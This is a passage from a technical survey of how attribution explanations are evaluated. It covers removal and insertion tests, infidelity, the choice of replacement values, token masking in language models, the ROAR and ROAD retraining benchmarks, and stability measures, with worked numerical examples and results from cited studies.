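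Sometimes no ranking of features is best at every step. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, show that if the best set of each size contains all the smaller best sets, then the top *k* features in the ranking with the highest insertion AUC are the best set of size *k*, for every *k*. This condition can fail. For example, if feature 3 alone gives an output of 0.6, while features 1 and 2 give an output of 1 together but 0 separately, then the best single feature is 3 and the best pair is 1 and 2. A ranking that starts with feature 3 cannot have the best pair as its first two features.

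### Testing the size of the scores

A deletion curve would stay the same if the highest score were a hundred times larger. To test magnitudes, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced infidelity, the expected squared gap between the change that the scores predict and the change observed:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_j I_j\phi_j - \big[f(x) - f(x-I)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

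Here $\phi_j$ is the score of feature $j$ and $I$ is a random change to the input. If removing a feature takes it from 1 to 0, then $I_j$ is 1 for the removed features and 0 for the others, and the predicted change in the model's output is the sum of the removed features' scores. An infidelity of 0 means that the scores predict the output change exactly for every sampled $I$.

For OR at (1, 1), Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give each feature ½, as calculated earlier. If the test removes one feature, the scores predict a drop of ½ but the output does not change, so the squared gap is ¼. If it removes both, the predicted and observed drops are both 1. A test that removes one feature with probability $q$ and both otherwise therefore gives an infidelity of $q/4$.

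Scores of 0 for both features would be exact for single removals but wrong by 1 for the joint removal, giving an infidelity of $1-q$. Scores of ½ have lower infidelity when $q$ is below 0.8, and scores of 0 have lower infidelity when $q$ is above 0.8. No pair of scores is exact for every removal, because the separate effects do not add up to the joint effect. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes reporting how close a model is to additive alongside any fidelity score. Readers can then tell whether a poor fidelity score reflects a poor explanation or a model, like OR, that no additive explanation could describe well.

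Faithfulness correlation removes random subsets of features and correlates the sum of each subset's scores with the resulting drop in output. The protocol with 100-step curves uses 100 random subsets, each containing about 5% of the image's colour values. The correlation depends only on the relative sizes of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten leaves it unchanged but can greatly increase infidelity. Infidelity can therefore penalise a method merely because its scores are on a different scale from the output.

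Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each give the best score to a different explanation of the same prediction. Their example is a function of four binary features that outputs 20 at (1, 1, 1, 1). They compute infidelity by removing one feature at a time, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness using the two highest-scoring features.

| Scores of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
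|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The scores 12, 3, 2 and 1 equal the drops from removing each feature alone, so their infidelity is 0. But keeping only features 1 and 2 gives an output of 1, while keeping only features 2 and 3 gives 7. Feature 1 adds a lot to the output when all the other features are present, but little when only feature 2 is. This happens even though restoring a feature never lowers the function's output.

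### The choice of replacement value

A photograph with half its pixels blacked out is unlike the images the model was trained on, and the model's output may fall for that reason alone. ROAR, a benchmark, addresses this problem by retraining the model after removing features. The tests in this section keep the original model, and their results depend on what replaces the missing features.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much it matters what replaces the removed features. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using a standard image classifier and 11 kinds of replacement, including noise, constant values such as zero or the mean, shuffled nearby pixels and filtered versions of the image. The methods' ranking on the deletion test depended strongly on the replacement.

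The order was more stable under insertion. Picard and colleagues measured each altered image's distance from its nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from more realistic images earlier in the process. This explains why insertion was more stable, but it is worrying because a method can score well by restoring whatever makes the image resemble the training data again.

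Even for a linear model, $f(x) = \sum_j w_jx_j + b$, the replacement can determine which feature matters more and which attribution method scores best. Setting feature $j$ to zero changes the output by $w_jx_j$. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes it by $w_j/2$ on average, whatever the value of $x_j$. With weights of 1 and 3 and feature values of 5 and 1, zeros change the output by 5 and 3, so the first feature matters more. Noise changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, so the second feature matters more. Picard and colleagues prove that occlusion and Integrated Gradients achieve the best possible deletion score when zeros replace the features, and that the plain gradient does when the test adds noise.

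A good replacement should remove information without making the image unrealistic. In Picard and colleagues' tests, the standard replacements that removed more information also pushed images further from the training data. The network still confidently classified most images made entirely of replacement values, so even those images were not neutral.

Filling the gap with realistic content from a generative model does not solve the problem. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow, the generative model replaces it with new snow, so the prediction does not change even though the classifier depends on snow.

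Picard and colleagues instead generate an image that brings activity in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. This method gave a better balance between removing information and staying realistic, but each network needs its own image.

Other researchers avoid relying on a single arbitrary replacement. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages results over black, mean-coloured and blurred replacements, although an average can hide opposite results from different replacements. In *DocXEval* (2026), Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues test combinations of replacements for models that read scanned documents, because words, page positions and image patches each need a different kind. They replace a random 10%, 25%, 40% or 80% of the features and measure how well the model still performs. High performance may mean that the altered documents remain realistic, but it may also mean that the replacements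 removed very little.

The size of the removed pieces matters for the same reason. Yeh and colleagues also remove whole squares, pointing out that removing scattered pixels loses little information because the neighbouring pixels remain.

### The order of removal

Removing the highest-scoring features first tests the top of a ranking, and removing the lowest-scoring ones first tests the bottom. *Learn to Rank* reports the model's accuracy for both orders. Removing the lowest-scoring features first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order, if both tests use the same replacement. Møller and colleagues show that the two AUCs then carry the same information. They follow the usual practice of using zeros for deletion and blur for insertion, so differences between deletion and insertion results can come from the replacement as well as the order.

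Tests also differ in how they treat negative scores. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, ranks features by the magnitude of their scores. For example, the output $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$ at (1, 1, 1) has correct scores of 3, −2 and 1. Setting features to zero one after another, largest magnitude first, gives outputs of −1, 1 and 0, which average 0. Going from the most positive score to the most negative gives −1, −2 and 0, which average −1. A lower average counts as better, so the same scores look better in the second test, which leaves the feature with the negative score until last because removing it raises the output.

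### Methods built from the test

Occlusion scores are computed by removing features, so a removal test is not a neutral way to evaluate them. Yeh and colleagues prove that the plain gradient minimises infidelity for vanishingly small changes to single features. They also show that, with the right scaling, occlusion scores minimise it when the test sets single features to zero, and Shapley values minimise it under a particular weighting of feature subsets. The choice of which features to remove can therefore determine which method scores best.

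Occlusion was the most faithful method overall in Saifullah and colleagues' comparison of 13 methods. Like occlusion itself, their tests replace parts of the input, so this result is good evidence that occlusion predicts the effect of such replacements, but weaker evidence that it describes how the model handles ordinary documents.

Møller and colleagues train a neural network to produce scores with the highest possible insertion AUC. They report that it also performed well on measures it was not trained to optimise, including a stability measure. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) likewise optimises insertion curves directly, then examines the computation inside the network being explained. A high insertion AUC shows that the retained pixels are enough to produce the prediction along that sequence of images, but not that the network reaches the prediction in the same way when it sees the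 whole image.

### Agreement between the metrics

Saifullah and colleagues compared 17 metrics on four models and eight datasets. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly with one another. However, the researchers judged infidelity unreliable in the version they used, which adds noise to the replacement values. They also rejected monotonicity, another faithfulness metric.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* compares metrics by how they rank four attribution methods, in 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. Within a combination, the ranking from its new metric correlated on average at 0.45 with the ranking from faithfulness correlation and at 0.43 with the ranking from infidelity. At these correlations, two metrics can easily rank different methods first. In image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel, *Toward Faithful Segmentation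 Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) reports that insertion ranks methods differently from deletion and tends to favour broader maps. Even metrics that agree may be wrong, because metrics that use the same replacement for removed features can share its errors.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is legitimate. A list of important words can be read as a claim that the prediction depends on those words or as a claim that they are enough to support it, and different tests suit the two claims. Analysts should therefore choose a test based on how people will use the explanation. This explains the disagreement over OR, but it less clearly explains Picard and colleagues' results, where only the choice of replacement varied. Shanklin and colleagues do not settle whether that choice is part of the claim or a source of measurement error.

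### Removing tokens from language models

When testing a language model, researchers must choose what to put in place of a removed token. *Tracing the Evidence* uses padding tokens, the filler that normally makes texts equal in length. *DMDIntel* (2026) uses blank spaces and measures the fall in accuracy and confidence. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the token that marks the end of a text. Its deletion test masks the top-ranked tokens in 20 steps and, after each step, recalculates the probability the model assigns to its original response.

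*DeltaTrace* also reports a test that takes magnitude into account. The test masks tokens, then compares the remaining share of the response's score with the remaining share of positive attribution. For example, if the masked tokens held 60% of the positive attribution, the test compares the remaining share of the score with 40%.

Removing a method's top-ranked tokens can cause a large drop in accuracy even when the method has missed other relevant tokens. *DMDIntel* reports this for Integrated Gradients on a hate-speech dataset, where the method picked out a few toxic keywords but missed words that mattered through their context.

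Attribution is also harder for long responses because each generated token depends on earlier generated tokens as well as the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, criticise methods that add up only the prompt's direct influence on each generated token. Suppose an answer takes 20% of its influence from prompt token A and 80% from an earlier generated token, which depended entirely on prompt token B. Counting only direct influence gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0, while tracing influence through the earlier token gives B 0.8.

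A deletion test that keeps the response fixed can miss the influence of part of the prompt. If the model copied a number from the prompt into its reasoning, the copy remains when the test masks the number in the prompt. Masking may lower the probability of copying the number, but later steps can still use the copy.

### Controlling how much text remains

Removing whole blocks of tokens can leave very unnatural text. Two softer tests, Soft-NC for comprehensiveness and Soft-NS for sufficiency, instead remove tokens at random, with probabilities set by their scores. To remove a token, they set its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero. If a token's score is 0.8, Soft-NC removes it with probability 0.8, while Soft-NS keeps it with probability 0.8.

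Let $P$ be the model's probabilities for the next token given the original text, and let $P_{\text{kept}}$, $P_{\text{removed}}$ and $P_0$ be the probabilities after the sufficiency test, after the comprehensiveness test and with every embedding set to zero. With $H$ as the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions,

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\,H(P,P_0) - H(P,P_{\text{kept}})\big)}{H(P,P_0)}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H(P,P_{\text{removed}})}{H(P,P_0)}.$$

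Higher results are better on both the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can do well on both without choosing the right words. If its attribution scores are large on average, it keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test.

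On film reviews, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS result of 0.132. Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and reached 0.089, while a method called Value Zeroing kept 8 and reached 0.032. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, beat random scores, keeping 62 words and reaching 0.138.

Their corrected tests, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every score to a power $\alpha$ chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

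$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha} = \pi,$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. Scores of 0.81 and 0.01, for example, have an average of 0.41. Taking square roots gives 0.9 and 0.1, with an average of 0.5. The order stays the same, but every method now keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

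After the correction, random scores now came last on sufficiency on the film reviews for both Llama and a second model, Mistral, while Value Zeroing came first or second. No method was consistently best on sufficiency across the five datasets. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models.

The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring. On each model, random scores had a higher average than at least two established methods, and on one model they ranked first on a dataset of short film-review sentences. Most methods beat random scores only at targets above about 0.5. Huang and Chan do not know whether the models need more context at lower targets or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order. Zeroed embeddings are also still unlike anything in ordinary text.

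Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, compared their method with others using the earlier Soft-NC and Soft-NS, so differences in average score could have contributed to HETA's lead. HETA's formula also includes the change in the model's predictions when a token is masked, so the method already contains a version of the test.

### Stored knowledge and unnatural text

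Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that removal tests are unreliable for large language models. Their subject is models' explanations of their own answers, but the objection also applies to attribution scores. A model can ignore the text and answer from knowledge stored during training, or keep predicting a sentiment after all the emotional words are removed. Unnatural text can also make it refuse to answer, and even a missing comma can change its answer.

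Removing a relevant passage may barely change a model's output if the model has already stored the same information, so the passage can look unimportant. An irrelevant word can look important if removing it damages the text and the output changes in response to that damage.

In reply to the point about stored knowledge, Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves note that an explanation may be wrong if the prediction stays the same without the words it marks as important. Suppose a prompt includes a passage naming the capital of France, and the model gives the right answer with or without it. A removal test correctly shows that the passage has little functional importance for that answer, but the model may still have used the passage when it was there. As with OR, removing one of two sufficient sources does not show whether the model did not use that source or used it but could replace it.

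Removing part of a prompt can damage the text, and comparing the effect with that of random removals of the same size, as Huang and Chan do, shows how much of it comes from damage alone. Measuring the probability of the original response avoids having to interpret a newly written refusal. But if the damaged prompt makes a refusal more likely, the original response becomes less probable, and the removed text still scores as more important.

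Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid deleting the token at all. For a prompt $p$ and response $r$, their score for the token at position $\mu$ is

$$A_\mu = \log\frac{\Pr(r\mid p)}{\Pr(r\mid p \text{ with the token at } \mu \text{ unknown})}.$$

The denominator averages the response's probability over every token that could fill the position, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it given the rest of the prompt. If the response has a probability of 0.5 with the actual token and 0.05 on average, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. Implausible replacements get little weight, so unnatural text affects the score much less.

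Like conditional permutation, this method gives a low score to anything the context determines. In a prompt about Los Angeles, the model may be almost certain that "Angeles" follows "Los". Averaging over the alternatives then barely changes the response's probability, so "Angeles" scores close to zero even if the answer depends on the city.

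## Removing features and training the model again

The ROAR benchmark (short for "remove and retrain") avoids testing a network on unfamiliar, altered images by training a new network on images with the same kind of gaps. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Hooker of the permutation experiments.)

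### The ROAR procedure

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. Compute an attribution map for every image in the training and test sets.
3. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour.
4. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

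An attribution method scores better under ROAR when the retrained network is less accurate. Drop-and-refit importance for tables deletes the same column from every row, but ROAR removes different pixels from each image, so the positions of the removed pixels can themselves carry information.

Sara Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three collections of photographs: Food 101, the bird collection Birdsnap, and ImageNet, which covers a wide range of objects. For each setting they trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They also included two controls that ignore the network being explained, a random choice of pixels and an edge-detecting filter.

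When 90% of ImageNet pixels were removed at random, a retrained network still classified 63.53% of test images correctly, compared with 76.68% on clean images. Without retraining, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most images, but the original network could not use it.

The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy, in per cent, after removal of the top-ranked 90% of pixels.

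| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 66.7 | 84.5 | 76.7 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 |
| Edge filter | 44.3 | 69.6 | 65.9 |
| Plain gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 | 66.8 |
| Guided Backprop | 59.8 | 75.7 | 70.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 12.4 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 9.2 | 15.7 | 10.4 |

The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a gradient that blocks negative signals on their way back through the network) all did worse than random, with a few exceptions at lower removal levels. On Birdsnap, for example, removing Guided Backprop's top 10% left an accuracy of 58.5%, slightly below the 60.1% for random removal.

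SmoothGrad averages the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image, and it usually did no better than the method whose scores it averaged. When SmoothGrad used plain gradients, removing 90% of the pixels barely affected accuracy on Birdsnap, which was still 65.0%. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did much better than random removal. Squaring the scores without averaging over noisy copies did only slightly better than random removal.

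### Retraining on data with a known answer

Before the large experiment, Sara Hooker and colleagues tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only the first four carry a signal $z$:

$$x_i = \frac{a_i z}{10} + d_i\eta + \frac{\epsilon_i}{10}, \qquad y = 1 \text{ if } z > 0.$$

Here $a_i$ is zero for the other twelve features, $\eta$ is noise that all 16 features share, and $\epsilon_i$ is separate noise for each feature. The researchers removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. The accuracy of a least-squares model soon fell when they didn't retrain it, so this ranking looked good. When they did retrain it, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and started on the informative ones.

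Sara Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong answer. But the twelve features are suppressor variables, so removing them harms a model that uses them to cancel the shared noise. A new model can do without them because it can cancel the noise by combining the four informative features, which contain signal and noise in different proportions.

A related problem arises when several features carry the same information, because accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Sara Hooker and colleagues therefore test several removal levels and look for a sudden drop. They also warn that a retrained model may rely on a redundant feature that the original didn't use. For this reason, they advise against using ROAR on models that don't use some of their inputs, unless one recomputes the scores after each round of training.

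### Strongly negative scores

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the poor results of well-known methods. ROAR removes pixels in order from the most positive score to the most negative. A pixel with a strongly negative score matters a lot because it counts against the predicted class, yet ROAR removes it last. Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue.

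Suppose a collection has equal numbers of zebra and tiger photographs, and stripes are visible in every zebra photograph and 40% of the tiger photographs. Only 29% of the striped photographs show tigers, so stripes are mainly evidence for "zebra". In a zebra photograph the stripes get positive scores, so ROAR removes them. In a tiger photograph they may get negative scores and remain. After removal, every photograph that still has stripes shows a tiger, and the new network can learn this rule. Cai and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, removal makes such shared features more informative about the class for which they have negative scores.

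A feature can get a negative score even when it supports the predicted class. Classifiers usually turn raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the raw scores for "tiger" and "zebra" start out equal, and stripes raise the first by 1 and the second by 2, the probability of "tiger" falls from 50% to 27%. An attribution of that probability gives the stripes a negative score.

Sara Hooker and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. On Birdsnap, they also trained networks on only 10% of the pixels. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy was 62.6% using the highest-scoring pixels and 60.3% using the lowest-scoring ones. A random 10% gave about 38%, so both ends of the ranking were much more informative than randomly chosen pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared, which has no negative scores, gave 55.3% for the top 10% and 12.4% for the bottom 10%.

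### Keeping features instead of removing them

The simplest remedy is to rank pixels by the magnitude of their scores, so that those with strongly negative scores are also removed early. Cai and colleagues also propose tests that keep the highest-scoring pixels and remove the rest. In these tests, higher accuracy is better.

- Keep-and-retrain trains a new network from scratch on the altered images.
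- Keep-and-fine-tune continues training the original network, on 20% of the altered training images.
- A cheaper version of keep-and-fine-tune adjusts only the network's last layer, on 10% of the images. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster than keep-and-retrain.

Fine-tuning only the last layer also keeps the tested model closer to the original, because the earlier layers process the image as before. Cai and colleagues pair this test with one that removes pixels by magnitude and then adjusts the last layer.

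They applied the tests to three small image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), and CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (photographs of objects and animals). The extended version of *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) gives the following accuracies, in per cent, with 90% of pixels removed.

| Test | Images | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
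| ROAR (lower is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 97.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 84.2 | 79.5 |
| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 62.2 | 65.9 | 60.7 |
| Keep-and-retrain (higher is better) | MNIST | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| | STL-10 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 72.0 |
| Keep, tune last layer (higher is better) | MNIST | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
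| | STL-10 | 15.3 | 19.2 | 19.6 | 36.3 |
| Remove by magnitude, tune last layer (lower is better) | MNIST | 32.9 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 11.4 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 19.7 |
| | STL-10 | 15.3 | 13.2 | 14.5 | 13.2 |

Under ROAR, every method does worse than random, and Integrated Gradients comes last on MNIST. In the tests that keep pixels, Integrated Gradients comes first on all three datasets, although its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 after full retraining is smaller than the variation between runs. Removing by magnitude does not help on CIFAR-10, where no method beats random at this level.

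Cai and colleagues support the new tests partly by pointing out that the results match the ranking they expect from theory, with Integrated Gradients ahead of SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad ahead of the plain gradient. The results therefore can't also serve as independent evidence for the theory. The tests also favor Integrated Gradients because they replace removed pixels with the same baseline value that it uses to compute its scores.

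Integrated Gradients does not always do well on the new tests, however. On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues measured the average gap in accuracy between keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the strongest ones, adjusting only the last layer in both tests. The gap for Integrated Gradients was 21.5 percentage points with ResNet-50 but only 3.3 with Swin-T, a network with a different design. A version that adds noise along the path from the baseline had a gap of about 30 points with both networks. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gradient may be uninformative along much of the straight path in Swin-T, or that effects may cancel out, as they do for exclusive-or. They did not test either explanation directly.

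Sara Hooker and colleagues had already tried keep-and-retrain and rejected it because the methods' results were too close together. Cai and colleagues reply that the original comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones, which made ROAR look better at telling methods apart. The original ImageNet results also depend on the choice of test. VarGrad, applied to gradients, was among the best methods under ROAR, but when only its top 10% of pixels were kept, accuracy was 53.4%, compared with 63.6% for random pixels and 70.4% for Integrated Gradients.

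### Information in the shape of the gaps

A network trained on altered images can also learn from the location of the removed pixels. Suppose the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, ROAR replaces it with a flat patch, and the new network predicts the side from the position of the patch. Accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good method a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*.

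They measured the effect on CIFAR-10 by training networks only on black-and-white masks showing which pixels had been selected for removal. With masks from one attribution method, the networks reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for networks trained on the full images.

The Birdsnap results for Guided Backprop also point to this kind of leak. Retrained networks scored 55.5% with half of the pixels removed and 59.8% with 90% removed. Removing more pixels cannot add information about the bird to those that remain, so the higher score probably came from information in the pattern of removed pixels.

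Rong and colleagues make the gaps harder to see by filling each one with a weighted average of the eight surrounding pixels:

$$x_{\text{missing}} = \tfrac16(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac1{12}(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours}).$$

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations must be solved together. Adding a little random noise to the filled pixels then keeps a network from detecting that they are exact averages of their neighbours.

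This change made the results much more consistent. With a fixed replacement colour and retraining, the rankings of eight attribution methods under highest-first and lowest-first removal had a correlation of −0.01. With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 for highest-first removal and 0.94 for lowest-first.

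Rong and colleagues therefore drop the retraining and call the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD takes about 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR. It is in effect a deletion test with more carefully chosen replacement values.

The filling also changed how the methods ranked. They compared four versions of Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, removing the highest-scored pixels first and retraining the model. SmoothGrad came last with the fixed colour and first with the new filling, while VarGrad fell from second to last. Sara Hooker and colleagues' preference for VarGrad over SmoothGrad may therefore depend on using a fixed replacement colour.

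### A bias towards smooth maps

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that processing a map without looking at the model can improve its ROAR score. They start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let $Z$ stand for the model and the attribution method, $A$ for the map of an image $X$, and $\tilde A$ for the map after processing that uses nothing but the map itself. Then

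$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X) \le I(Z;A\mid X),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing cannot add information about the model. It can still improve the ROAR score, as an example with two pixels shows.

Each of two pixels is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the correct label is the value of pixel 1. An attribution map marks one pixel as important, with an equal chance of choosing either, and gives it a score of 2 and the other a score of 1. ROAR removes the marked pixel.

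- If the map marks pixel 1, the new model can only guess, so its accuracy is 50%.
- If the map marks pixel 2, the new model reads the label from pixel 1, so its accuracy is 100%.

The average accuracy is 75%. If we replace the first score with the sum of the two scores, and the second with that sum minus 0.1, every map becomes (3, 2.9) and no longer shows which pixel the original map marked. ROAR then always removes pixel 1, so accuracy falls to 50% and the ROAR score improves. ROAR can also penalise a correct map. If a badly trained model relies on pixel 2, a correct map marks pixel 2, but removing that pixel does not affect a newly trained model.

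ROAR has a more specific bias on real images. Song and colleagues used CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, to compare removing random scattered pixels with removing a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy after retraining, in per cent.

| Area removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
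| One rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

The rectangle gets a far better ROAR score than the scattered gaps, although neither kind of removal uses any information about the model. A large rectangle can hide the bird completely, while scattered gaps leave parts visible all over it. An attribution method can therefore get a better ROAR score just by producing smooth maps, in which high attribution scores lie close together.

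Song and colleagues then blurred the maps of real attribution methods and controls, making 81 comparisons across three image collections, nine kinds of map and three removal levels. Gaussian blur lowered the retrained accuracy in 76 of them. Another filter, which gives each pixel the highest score in its neighbourhood, lowered it in 74. These counts include very small differences. Among unfiltered maps, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods, depending on the collection and removal level.

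Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) reported an earlier sign of this bias in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. Two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than theirs under ROAR on CIFAR-10, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps.

Blurring can make a map more accurate when neighbouring pixels have similar importance, because averaging their scores reduces noise. The information-theoretic result does not rule this out, so the blurring experiment alone cannot show that ROAR wrongly favours smoother maps. The comparison of scattered pixels with rectangles is stronger evidence, because neither contains any information about the model that averaging could recover.

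The bias may also help explain the original ROAR results. Sara Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. In a test that keeps pixels, this could be a disadvantage, because one small area shows less of an image than the same number of scattered pixels. This would fit VarGrad's fall below random on ImageNet.

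ROAD does not remove the bias. Gaussian blur improved the ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons, and the other filter improved it in 76. ROAD's way of filling gaps may contribute to it. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so their average restores an isolated pixel well, but it cannot restore the middle of a large gap. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of each method's maps alongside its ROAR or ROAD score. Comparing each method with random masks of similar smoothness would be a more direct check.

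### Whether the model uses a feature or could replace it

Even an unbiased retraining test would measure whether a new model can do the task without a feature, while ablation measures how much the existing model's output depends on it. In the earlier example of a feature and its exact copy, model A fails without $x_1$, but a new model does just as well with $x_2$.

The same distinction applies to a network's internal components. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, studied networks that label each of 4,096 positions along a chromosome by which of two populations the DNA there came from. Each network has nine blocks, each of which lets a position draw on information from further away. The first block alone covers 9 positions, and all nine together cover 2,049. To measure how much the eight long-range blocks contribute, Tian removed them from trained networks and also trained new networks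 without them.

On simulated genomes, removing the blocks from a trained network lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, while training without them lowered it by 4.2, a ratio of 8.3. On real human genomes, the losses were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1.

The difference comes from normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activity by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. These networks compute both over the whole sequence, so every position receives a summary of all the others. The labels come in long runs, often spanning the whole sequence, so this summary is nearly enough to identify the label. Because each block has its own normalisation layers, removing blocks from a trained network also removes much of the summary, and the remaining weights were not trained to work without it. A new network trained with only one block learns to get the summary from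 that block's normalisation layers.

Tian tested this explanation by changing only the normalisation. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, at one level of difficulty.

| Normalisation during use | Removed from trained network | Trained without the blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Separately at each position | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Fixed values saved from training | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
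| Over the sequence, each channel separately | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Over the sequence, channels in groups | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

The two measurements nearly agree when the layers do not provide a summary of the current sequence, but differ more than ninefold when they do. The results are averages over three training runs, but chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

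Ablation and retraining can also show different trends. In a version of the experiment that removed fewer blocks, Tian measured the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that remained. As the task became harder, this share fell from 79% to 28% after ablation, but only from 97% to 90% after retraining. Ablation alone would suggest that the long-range blocks matter much more for harder tasks.

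Both measurements are correct for the networks they describe. An engineer deciding whether to include the long-range blocks in a new network needs the retraining result, but one deleting them from a trained network should expect the much larger loss. Neither result shows how much of the trained network's dependence on the blocks comes from their longer range, because ablation also removes their normalisation layers.

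## Stability tests: changing the input, the model or the settings

A stability test measures how much attribution scores change when a researcher changes the input, the model or a setting of the attribution method. Researchers can run the test without knowing the correct scores, but to interpret the result they need to know whether the scores should have changed.

### Measures of change

Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of scores at input $x$. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the scores within a distance $r$ of $x$, and the local Lipschitz estimate divides the change in the scores by the change in the input:

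$$\mathrm{SENS}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|, \qquad \hat L(x) = \max_{0<\|x'-x\|\le r}\frac{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|}{\|x'-x\|}.$$

Testing random nearby inputs shows how much the scores typically change. An adversarial search looks for the nearby input that changes them most, so it comes closer to the true maximum change.

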